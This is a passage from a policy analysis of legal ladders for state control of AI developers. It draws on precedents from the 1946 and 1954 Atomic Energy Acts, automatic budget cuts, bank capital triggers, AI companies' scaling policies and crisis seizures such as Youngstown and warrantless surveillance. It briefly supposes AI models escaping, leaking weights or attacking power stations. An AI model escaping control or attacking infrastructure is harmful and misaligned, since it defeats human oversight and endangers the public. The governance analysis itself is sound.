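Congress, rather than a panicking executive, overrode the promise, and it did so by legislation. Most members never weighed the promise because it was secret and they did not know it existed, so those who might have objected to breaking it had no chance to. Allied governments that depend on American AI models are in a similar position if their access rests on a private understanding with the White House. They could ask Congress to approve the agreement openly and to include a section in the ladder that puts approved agreements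 first.

### How private companies got in

By 1954 the reasons for the monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so extreme secrecy no longer protected an American lead, as *Atomic Energy Acts* points out. Republicans, who had long favored private ownership, held the majority on the Joint Committee. Officials also worried about prestige. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and said that energy-hungry countries would drift toward the Soviet Union if the Soviets won it.

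The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under license and gave them access to much of the technical information, but the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel. In the law's findings, the U.S. Congress still wrote of "permitting the property of the United States to be used by others". Congress repealed that finding in August 1964 (U.S. Code, 2010) and ended the government's automatic title to the nuclear material in licensed plants.

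On the illustrative AI ladder, this would be a move from the top rung down to supervision, and it took 18 years. Moving down was also easier than moving up, because companies wanted the change, officials thought it would help the country compete, and nobody lost property. The history therefore provides little evidence about whether a government would respect limits when it wanted to move up the ladder against a company's will.

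The argument over the state's role continued after 1954. Two Democrats on the Joint Committee, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, thought private industry was moving too slowly, and in 1956 they proposed that the Commission itself build six reactors, each of a different design. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, so any company that had taken the 1954 law as a lasting settlement came close to being wrong within two years.

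The new law also gave the Commission three jobs that proved incompatible: building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The Commission granted a construction permit despite the reservations of its own panel of outside experts. Walker and Wellock conclude that the Commission's military and promotional duties gradually undermined public confidence in its safety work. The Commission ceased to exist in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing.

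This supports Bloomberg's worry about public shareholdings in AI companies. If Congress took over an AI developer, it would need to have someone other than the agency running the models decide whether a model was safe.

The Commission's licensing method may be more useful than its structure. It issued a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that a plant would be safe, and it left some technical questions open until the company applied for an operating license. The technology was too young for universal standards, so officials judged each reactor separately. An AI regulator could likewise approve a training run first and decide on release once it had a finished model to test. But a company that has already spent billions will press hard for the second approval. The Commission's officials also knew that people could dispute letting construction start before every safety question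 was settled.

### Takeover powers that nobody has used

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the nuclear industry, but it kept the government's right to take over their plants. Three such powers are still in force.

| Provision | Trigger | What the government may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 108 | Congress declares war or a national emergency, and the NRC finds the step necessary for defense and security | Suspend licenses, retake nuclear material, enter plants and operate them or order their operation | When the war or emergency ends |
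| Section 186(c) | The NRC has revoked a license and finds the case extremely important to defense, health or safety | Enter and operate the plant before the usual legal procedures | No limit stated |
| Section 188 | The NRC has revoked a license and finds that public need or its own production program requires the plant to keep running | Take possession of the plant and have it operated | When the NRC judges that the need has passed, or a new license takes effect |

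All three require the government to pay just compensation.

Section 108 has the clearest trigger, since anyone can tell whether Congress has made a declaration. Under the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, the president cannot activate it alone, so the dozens of national emergencies presidents have declared since 1954 have not triggered it. Congress widened the power in 1959 by removing a phrase that had limited it to material distributed under one part of the law. As a result, when private companies gained ownership of their fuel in 1964, the government kept a right to take it back.

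The other two powers give the NRC much more freedom, because it decides whether to revoke the license and then whether the plant is important enough to take over. Under the U.S. Code, it can revoke a license for reasons that include breaking any NRC regulation. It must normally give the company notice and a chance to comply first, which provides some protection. Section 188 also requires the NRC to consult the agency that regulates the plant, such as a state electricity regulator, before taking over, but the NRC does not need that agency's consent.

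In a written answer from November 1989, the NRC (1989) stated that "none of these provisions has ever been exercised". Congress had never set aside money for the compensation either. The provisions were not used even in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor core partly melted and the company remained in charge of the plant. The section 108 power entered the reactor regulations in January 1956 and was still there in June 2026.

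The government may have gone thirty-five years without a takeover because it rarely had a reason to want one, so the absence of takeovers is weak evidence that the legal limits worked. Regulators could order repairs or shut a reactor down, and a reactor that had been shut down did not need a new operator. The record does not show what a president would do if a takeover seemed urgent and Congress had not declared an emergency. Other standby laws have faced that kind of pressure.

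The government's powers over nuclear plants are better evidence of how investors react to a takeover clause. By August 1955, a year after the law passed, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, more than the Commission had expected. Others held back, but Walker and Wellock attribute this to high costs, unanswered engineering questions and the risk of an accident. A published takeover power with compensation apparently did not deter companies. They may have accepted it easily because the government was also lending them the fuel and paying for much of the research.

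Section 188 also covers a case that the illustrative AI ladder does not, in which the public still needs a service after its operator has lost the right to provide it. If hospitals relied on a model whose developer had defied a block, shutting it down might cause more harm than running it under new management. A similar clause for AI could let administrators stop the dangerous services and keep the approved ones running until a licensed operator took over.

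### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now common in Washington. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not own it.

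For a takeover law, the most important difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI today is who built the technology. In 1946 the government owned the country's one atomic program, so Congress could create the Atomic Energy Commission without opposition from shareholders. Today several private companies compete to build the most advanced AI, and each has investors, customers and lobbyists.

Nuclear material is also much easier to take back than software. If officials remove a kilogram of plutonium from a plant, the plant no longer has it, but if they seize a model's weights, any copy on another computer still works. The recapture power in section 108 would therefore do little about a model that had already leaked. For this reason, some researchers see advanced chips as a closer equivalent of fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43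 studies, reports two objections that supporters of this idea themselves raise: chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights.

The 1946 Act could also define what it controlled in terms of physics. Its definition of plutonium still applied as reactors improved, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers different AI models each year. It was also clear whether a bomb worked, because it either exploded or did not. AI capabilities improve by degrees, and experts disagree about which of them are dangerous. According to several of the studies in Hatz's review, AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the risk.

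A government monopoly on AI would also be more disruptive than the one on nuclear energy was. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for nuclear policy to serve as its model. When Congress closed nuclear energy to private companies in 1946, no household or hospital depended on it. An equally broad restriction on AI would interrupt work throughout the economy. OODA Loop treats the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalization in its reply to a proposal for AI infrastructure that the government would own and companies would operate.

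Some defenders of the comparison do not claim that the two technologies are alike. Hatz argues that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI shows what an AI policy needs. She also thinks the radical proposals of the 1940s, which included international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, make it easier to discuss ambitious ideas now. Gibbons criticizes much of the analogy but finds it helpful on one point. Just as a president can launch nuclear weapons alone, the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people.

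Others defend the institutions that grew out of the 1946 Act. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points to the Energy Department's almost 80 years of experience in protecting nuclear secrets, its supercomputers and its practice of working through contractors. Schneier and Sanders similarly propose turning failed AI companies into national laboratories. This use of the precedent is more convincing than calling for a new Manhattan Project, because it relies on existing organizations and does not depend on AI being like uranium. The record on secrecy is mixed, though. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and one of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not keep rivals far behind in AI.

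In August 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs proposed the ATOMIC Act, which would have Energy Department laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before release. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), a model generating restricted data would count as an "AI nuclear incident". The 1946 drafters were thinking of people who might reveal secrets, but their definition of restricted data also covers secrets that a machine works out from public sources.

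Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Supporters of an AI ladder could take this as a reason to have a bill ready for the next such moment, though the one the Interim Committee had ready in 1945, the May-Johnson bill, did not pass. After ten months of public argument, Congress replaced it with a bill that put civilians in charge. Congress had time for this because the government already controlled the bombs. If a dangerous model were spreading between computers, legislators might have to vote on whatever draft was available.

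## Do triggers agreed in advance fire when they should?

The US government has never used its powers to take over nuclear plants, so they provide little evidence about forbearance, in which a trigger's conditions are met but the state does nothing. Budget laws, banking rules and AI developers' own safety policies are more informative because their conditions have been met many times.

These cases can't show how often triggers fire in general, because many of them are famous for going wrong, and rules that work attract less attention. Some triggers are also meant as threats. If Congress saves money to avoid an automatic cut, the rule has worked even though the cut never happens. Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and similarly warns that six cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes.

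### The deficit limits of 1985

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set yearly limits on the US federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If official forecasts put the deficit too far above the limit, the president had to order cuts across most programs, with half coming from defense. Social Security and Medicaid were among the exempt programs. Phil Gramm, who helped write the law, later said that the aim was to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to make them.

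The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

| Budget year | Cuts ordered | What happened to them | Final deficit above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took full effect | About $50 billion |
| 1987 | None | Forecast was $3 billion below the trigger | About $5 billion |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | Canceled after two months and replaced by a budget deal | $11 billion |
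| 1989 | None | Forecast was $0.5 billion below the trigger | About $17 billion |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced them to under $5 billion | More than $120 billion |
| 1991 | More than $80 billion | Congress suspended and then canceled them | Congress replaced the system |

After the Supreme Court struck down the procedure that had produced $11.7 billion in cuts, Congress had to vote on the cuts again, and it kept them. In 1987 Congress relaxed the limits. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the new limit for 1989 was loose enough for Congress to avoid that year's cuts with very little saving. The 1991 cuts would have taken about a third of the money from the affected programs, and Congress rewrote the law instead.

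The trigger also measured the wrong thing, a deficit forecast made around the start of the budget year, and nobody had to act if the deficit grew afterward. The forecast for 1990 was $116 billion, but the final deficit was $220 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the government could also improve the figures by delaying payments or selling assets, without changing its long-term finances.

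The threat did have some effect. The deal that replaced the 1988 cuts saved about $34 billion that year, more than the cuts would have, though Congress was also under pressure from the stock market crash the day before President Reagan issued the first order. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, argued that the law had slowed the growth of federal spending, after inflation, from 4 percent a year in the early 1980s to 1.4 percent. Mitchell was campaigning to keep the law, and spending might have slowed anyway once Reagan's military buildup ended.

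In 1990 Congress stopped trying to control the deficit itself, which depends heavily on the economy, and instead required itself to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits or face automatic spending cuts. The current version of this "pay-as-you-go" rule dates from 2010. After a huge tax and spending law in 2025, CBO (2025), the budget office that advises Congress, estimated that the rule required $415 billion of cuts for 2026. That was more than all the spending the rule could cut, so the actual cuts would have been about $165 billion. In November 2025 Congress erased the $3.4 trillion balance that would have triggered the cuts.

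The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* reports that Congress has never let the cuts required by the 2010 PAYGO rule take effect after unfunded laws built up. It also credits the rule with keeping many unfunded bills from being considered. If so, the rule restrained small bills but not the largest ones.

### Seventeen postponements for doctors

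A 1997 law tied the fees that Medicare pays doctors to a spending target. If total spending on doctors' services went over the target, a formula reduced the fees in later years. The formula cut fees by 4.8 percent in 2002, but Congress blocked every later cut by passing new laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 such laws between 2003 and April 2014. The longest postponed the cut for two years and the shortest for one month.

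These postponements made the formula harder to follow. Congress stopped each cut but left the overspending behind it to be recouped later. From 2006 it wrote the laws so that when a postponement ended, fees would drop all at once to the level the formula would have set without it. By January 2012 the pending cut was 27.4 percent. Letting it happen was no longer realistic, because a cut of that size might have led many doctors to turn away Medicare patients.

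Ending the formula was difficult too, because budget forecasters had to assume that the law would take effect. They counted the cuts as future savings, so repeal appeared to cost well over $100 billion. Congress three times let a postponement expire before passing the next one. Medicare's normal two-week delay in paying claims covered the first two gaps, and Congress covered the third by making the next postponement retroactive. It abolished the formula in April 2015, just as fees were about to fall by 21 percent, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015).

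An AI ladder could run into the same trouble. Suppose a model fails its safety test and officials grant a three-month waiver so it can stay on sale while the developer repairs it. If they keep renewing the waiver, more hospitals and banks will rely on the model each time, so a block will do more damage and be harder to impose. Limiting how many customers the developer could add during a waiver would slow this.

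### The cuts that went ahead in 2013

In 2011 Congress told a committee of its members to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not pass a committee bill saving at least $1.2 trillion, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Congress split these cuts evenly between defense and other programs so that both parties would find them intolerable. The committee failed, and after Congress delayed the cuts by two months, about $85 billion of them took effect on March 1, 2013.

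The cuts went ahead even though nearly everyone disliked them. Stopping them required a new law, and Republicans, who controlled the House, could not agree with Democrats, who controlled the Senate and the presidency, on what should replace them.

Air travelers got relief from the sequester within a week. The Federal Aviation Administration began putting its air traffic controllers on unpaid leave on April 21, and the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)* reports that staff shortages delayed about 3 to 4 percent of flights. The Senate voted unanimously on April 25 to let the agency move up to $253 million from other accounts, the House agreed the next day, and the leave was over by April 27. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill to end sequester’s air travel delays flies through Congress* (2013) reported critics' complaints that Congress had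 done nothing about the loss of up to 70,000 preschool places for poor children and 4 million meals for elderly people.

The rest of the 2011 law had a mixed record. The law also lowered the limits on the spending that Congress approves each year. Lynch and Driessen (2022), in *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits*, found that Congress changed those limits for every year from 2013 to 2021, usually by raising them. But the automatic cuts to Medicare and some other permanent programs continued, and by 2019 Congress had extended them from 2021 to 2029 (Congressional Research Service, *The Budget Control Act*, 2019). Four of the five laws that extended the cuts also raised the spending limits for the next two years. Legislators relaxed the restraint they faced that year and promised more later, which fits Kydland and Prescott's argument.

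### When action needs a vote

Under the European Union's budget rules, the Stability and Growth Pact, a government whose deficit exceeded 3 percent of national income could face increasingly strict warnings and finally a fine. These penalties were not automatic, because each step needed a vote by the finance ministers of the member states.

By 2003 France and Germany had gone over the limit. In November the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the ministers to move both countries one step closer to fines, but the proposal did not win the necessary majority. Instead, the ministers welcomed the two countries' promises to get below 3 percent by 2005 and suspended the procedure (Mondaq, *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*). France and Germany were the two largest economies in the euro area, and any minister who voted to punish them might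 need their leniency later.

The Commission sued. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had used a procedure the rules did not provide (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). But it rejected as inadmissible the Commission's complaint that the ministers had failed to take the next step. Daniel Gros, who ran a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the ministers still had "the last word" on fines. For AI controls that escalate in steps, the ruling suggests that a court can more easily strike down an improper excuse for inaction than force officials to act.

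The EU later reversed the voting rule for some penalties, so that the Commission's proposal would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. That shifted the reluctance to penalise from the ministers to the Commission, which proposed fines of zero in 2016 after Spain and Portugal missed their targets.

Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, measured how often member states stayed within the pact's four main numerical limits from 1998 to 2019. On average they did so in just over half of cases, with large and lasting differences between countries. The figure does not account for the rules' many exceptions, so a country could legally break a limit. It also does not directly measure how often the EU acted when governments broke the limits.

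### Banks that met the trigger too late

In the 1980s American regulators often let insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. An undercapitalized bank must limit its growth and produce a plan to raise more capital. If a bank's equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must close it or take control within 90 days, unless they document why another course would be better. An inspector general must investigate any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a large amount.

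Prompt corrective action for banks is probably the closest existing law to an escalation ladder, and it was first severely tested in the 2008 financial crisis. *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. Regulators had used the procedure about ten times as often as before the crisis. Yet every bank that went through it for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through it.

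The comparison leaves out banks that raised capital and survived, and most of the regulators and others the GAO consulted thought the procedure encouraged banks to raise capital. But the comparison suggests that capital is a late sign of trouble, because it falls only after a bank recognizes its losses, and by then the bad loans may be years old. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on unsafe practices.

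A bank's official capital ratio can lag far behind its losses. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when it collapsed in March 2023, because the ratio left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. The capital trigger never fired, and no rule obliged supervisors to act on the other problems they had noticed.

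### What AI developers did with their own thresholds

Developers' safety policies are promises by companies, so they are only indirect evidence about governments, but they are the main record of how people behave when a trigger concerns what an AI model can do. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of twelve published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. The wording varied a lot. Meta wrote that it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, while xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize". All twelve policies explained how the company could change them.

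Anthropic acted on its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and better protection for the model weights. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution on biological risk with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies treated doubt as a reason to act, which few of the budget rules led anyone to do.

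Both still released their products. Anthropic had also made its promise easier to keep by changing its policy eight days before the launch, so that the stricter security standard no longer had to stop theft by some of its own employees. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticized this as a last-minute weakening. Anthropic could answer that defending against determined insiders is much harder than defending against outside criminals. Even so, when a company changes a requirement shortly before having to meet it, outsiders have less reason to trust its next one.

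### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could build the required safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

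Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The reasoning is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the same dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular risk reports and provides for outside review. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

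In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics are right that the promise failed as a commitment. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pause was always going to set Anthropic back most when rivals were close behind. Anthropic's defense is strongest as an argument about what it should do now. If stopping alone would achieve nothing, an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that nobody believes. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead and whether the risk is significant, so outsiders will struggle to tell when the new promise applies. The policy has also kept changing, reaching version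 3.4 by July 8.

Anthropic removed the trigger before anyone could establish that events had met it. It had never announced a pause under the old wording, so this was not forbearance in the strict sense. A statutory ladder would help with this problem because one company could not amend it. A rule that applied to every American developer would also remove part of the competitive excuse, although it would not cover foreign developers.

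### Why some triggers held

Making cuts automatic helped them take effect but didn't guarantee it. Both the 2013 cuts and the cuts to doctors' fees were due to happen unless Congress passed a law to stop them. Congress kept stopping the fee cuts because both parties were willing to pay doctors, while the 2013 cuts took effect because the parties could not agree on an alternative. An automatic block on an AI model would therefore be fairly likely to survive if politicians were divided over the developer, but much less likely to if the model had millions of users in every state.

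Users matter because they notice losing a service more than never getting it. Airline passengers who lost a service they were used to got help within a week. If a developer holds back a model before release, customers lose nothing they already have. A state that wants its block to last should finish its tests before release, or keep the first release small until it has the results.

The size of the required response mattered too. Congress accepted $11.7 billion of cuts in 1986 but refused more than $80 billion five years later. Anthropic added safeguards to a product it could still sell but withdrew its promise to stop training. This favors a series of many modest steps, so that officials rarely have to choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic. But modest steps would be too slow if a model had already escaped.

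Finally, several triggers depended on measures that changed too late. The fourth rung of the illustrative ladder has this fault because it responds to stolen weights or an escaped model after the damage has begun. Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved warnings suggest an earlier trigger. Supervision could begin automatically if inspectors find a serious security flaw and the developer hasn't repaired it within, say, 60 days. Outsiders can check a missed deadline more easily than a forecast of catastrophe, although inspectors who feared triggering supervision might stop rating flaws as serious.

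## Do governments keep to the legal route in a crisis?

The budget and banking cases mostly show governments doing too little, so evidence about overreach has to come from crises in which the law already offered a way to act and the government wanted to go faster or further. In six well-known cases, three American and three European, governments sometimes relied on an old standby law, sometimes bypassed existing procedures, and sometimes gave themselves new powers within days.

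### Using a law that was already there

The largest of the American takeovers, that of the railroads, followed the legal route. In August 1916, Congress added a clause to an army funding law that let the president take control of any transportation system "in time of war". The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, but President Woodrow Wilson did not use the clause until December. By then the federal railroad regulator had told Congress that voluntary cooperation between the companies would never be enough. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), the regulator recommended either suspending most antitrust law so that the railroads could work as one, or taking them over.

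On December 26, Wilson (1917) proclaimed that the government would take possession of the railroads at noon two days later. He left the companies' directors and staff in place under a Director General of Railroads and promised the owners yearly payments based on their average operating income over the previous three years. In March 1918 Congress passed the Federal Control Act, which put the payments into law and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. Congress described the act as an emergency measure that did not settle who should own the railroads in future.

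The courts supported the takeover. When North Dakota tried to make the railroads charge its own lower rates for journeys within the state, the US Supreme Court sided with the federal government in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919). The Transportation Act of 1920 ended federal control on March 1, 1920, 26 months after it began.

The railroad case is good evidence that a government can take over an industry lawfully and hand it back. It is weaker evidence that a standby law restrains anyone, because the 1916 clause set almost no limits for Wilson to exceed. Most of the limits came from the 1918 law, which Congress wrote after the takeover. Even the time limit was weak, because its 21 months began only at formal peace. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not formally make peace with Germany until 1921, after Congress had returned the railroads.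 If Congress had waited for the deadline, federal control could have lasted until 1923. An AI ladder would avoid this problem by counting temporary management from the day the administrators arrived.

The drafters of the 1916 clause had been thinking about moving troops, but President Truman also used it in a labor dispute. In August 1950 he cited it when he took over more than a hundred railroad companies, as the order in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1950) shows. American troops were fighting in Korea, but Congress had not declared war there, though the country was still formally at war with Germany and Japan.

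On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, placed Nexperia under the 1952 Goods Availability Act. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. Karremans feared that it was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company linked to its chief executive. No minister had used the act before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) describes the act as a law for extraordinary circumstances such as war.

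For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm its future in Europe, while normal production continued. This gave the government a good deal of control without owning a share. DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reports that the day after the minister imposed these restrictions, a specialized company court in Amsterdam found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run. The ruling supported the minister's worries about the company but did not decide whether he had used the 1952 law properly.

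China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's finished chips, and carmakers around the world ran short (Euronews (2025)). On November 19, fifty days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he said that China had taken steps to restore supplies and called this "a show of goodwill". The order was made under a law meant to keep goods available, but it led to a shortage, and the pressure to suspend it came from a foreign government. A state that took over an AI developer might face similar pressure if another country supplied the developer's chips.

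### Going around the procedure

Truman had no equivalent of the railroad clause when the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. He could, however, have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to try to keep the workers on the job for eighty days. Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people saw it as anti-labor, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman had instead sent the dispute to a wage board, which failed to settle it. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills.

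Other laws allowed the government to take property, but Truman had not met their conditions. One let the government seize plants that failed to fill compulsory military orders, but the government had placed none with the mills. The Defense Production Act at the time also let the government acquire property through the courts, a procedure the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", according to the opinions published by FindLaw. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize companies to stop strikes.

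Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled against the government on April 30, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day, so the government kept the mills. The US Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. He returned the mills, and the strike went ahead, lasting about seven weeks.

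The most influential opinion came from Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately. In the US Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, he divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has all the powers of the office plus any that Congress can delegate, and a court will rarely interfere.
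2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", because it consists only of the president's own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject.

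Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down other ways to deal with the problem.

For an AI ladder, this may matter more than the rule that one Congress cannot bind the next. If Congress has said nothing about taking over AI developers, a president who seizes one can argue that the case belongs in the twilight zone. A president who ignores a takeover procedure set out by Congress is probably in the third category. Justice Tom Clark believed that the Constitution gives presidents extensive powers in a grave emergency, but he voted against Truman because Congress had provided specific procedures and Truman had not followed them. Clark might have sided with Truman if those procedures had not existed.

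*Youngstown* would give less protection in a worse crisis. Justice Harold Burton pointed out that the strike was not comparable to an imminent invasion or attack, and he left open what a president could do in response to one. If an AI model were breaking into power stations, a government might well call that an attack. Truman's lawyers had also made it easier for the Court to rule against him by admitting that no statute authorized the seizure.

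Congress built on Jackson's third category when it wrote the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which generally required the government to get a court order for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. An exclusive-means clause made FISA's procedures and those for criminal wiretaps the only lawful ones. The House wanted to call them the exclusive "statutory" means, which might have left presidents free to claim a separate constitutional power. The final version dropped that word. The negotiators' report, published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, quotes Jackson on the "lowest ebb" of presidential power but acknowledges that the Supreme Court might disagree.

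The drafters also allowed the government to wiretap without court orders for 15 days after a declaration of war. The negotiators expected Congress to use that time to decide whether to change the law, with a committee proposing any changes within seven days and both houses voting within another seven.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House asked whether the National Security Agency could do more against terrorism, and the agency's director replied that it could not under its existing powers. In October, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the agency to intercept some international communications without a court order. The PSP IG Group, the inspectors general of five agencies, later found that the first legal opinion directly supporting the program was dated November 2, after the program had begun.

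John Yoo, the Justice Department lawyer who wrote that opinion, argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He did not discuss *Youngstown* or the 15-day wartime provision. His successors thought leaving out the 15-day provision was a serious omission, because it suggested that Congress meant FISA to apply in wartime.

Secrecy is a better explanation than speed for why Bush went around FISA. He personally decided which officials outside the NSA's operations could know about the program, and for more than a year and a half Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew. Bush did not need to go around the law to act quickly, because Congress amended it in October 2001, when it passed the Patriot Act, and would probably have agreed to further changes.

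The program had a kind of expiry date, because the president had to renew it about every 45 days. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff called these the "scary memos" and understood that the program was likely to continue if a memo identified a threat. No intelligence director ever refused to sign one. An expiry date on state control of an AI developer would be just as weak if the officials in control could renew it themselves.

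The press revealed the program in December 2005. The US Department of Justice (2006) defended it partly by citing a resolution of Congress that became law on September 18, 2001, and authorized military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. FISA made it a crime to conduct surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the administration argued that the resolution was such a statute (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*). The resolution did not mention wiretaps. Later laws can override the National Emergencies Act only by naming it, and a similar clause in FISA would have made the administration's argument much harder.

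The program ended in early 2007, after more than five years. A trial judge had ruled it unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case because the people suing could not show that the government had listened to them. The conflict between the law and the government's conduct ended largely because Congress amended FISA in 2008 to permit much of this kind of surveillance. The amendment also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the program.

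The steel companies could challenge the seizure of their mills because they knew about it at once and could afford good lawyers, while the targets of secret surveillance could do nothing until a newspaper revealed it. An open takeover of an AI developer would be more like the steel case. But if officials quietly persuaded a developer to hand over its model weights, the people with a reason to object might never find out. The exclusive-means clause in the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill before Congress, would have the same weakness, since people can't challenge a violation they don't know about.

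### Writing new powers in a few days

After rescuing UBS in 2008, Switzerland introduced "too big to fail" rules that required plans for restructuring a large bank in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the authorities had a plan ready but did not use it. Instead, they arranged over one weekend for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. The government used its constitutional emergency powers to issue ordinances that let the banks merge without a shareholder vote, and it promised billions in public money to cover possible losses.

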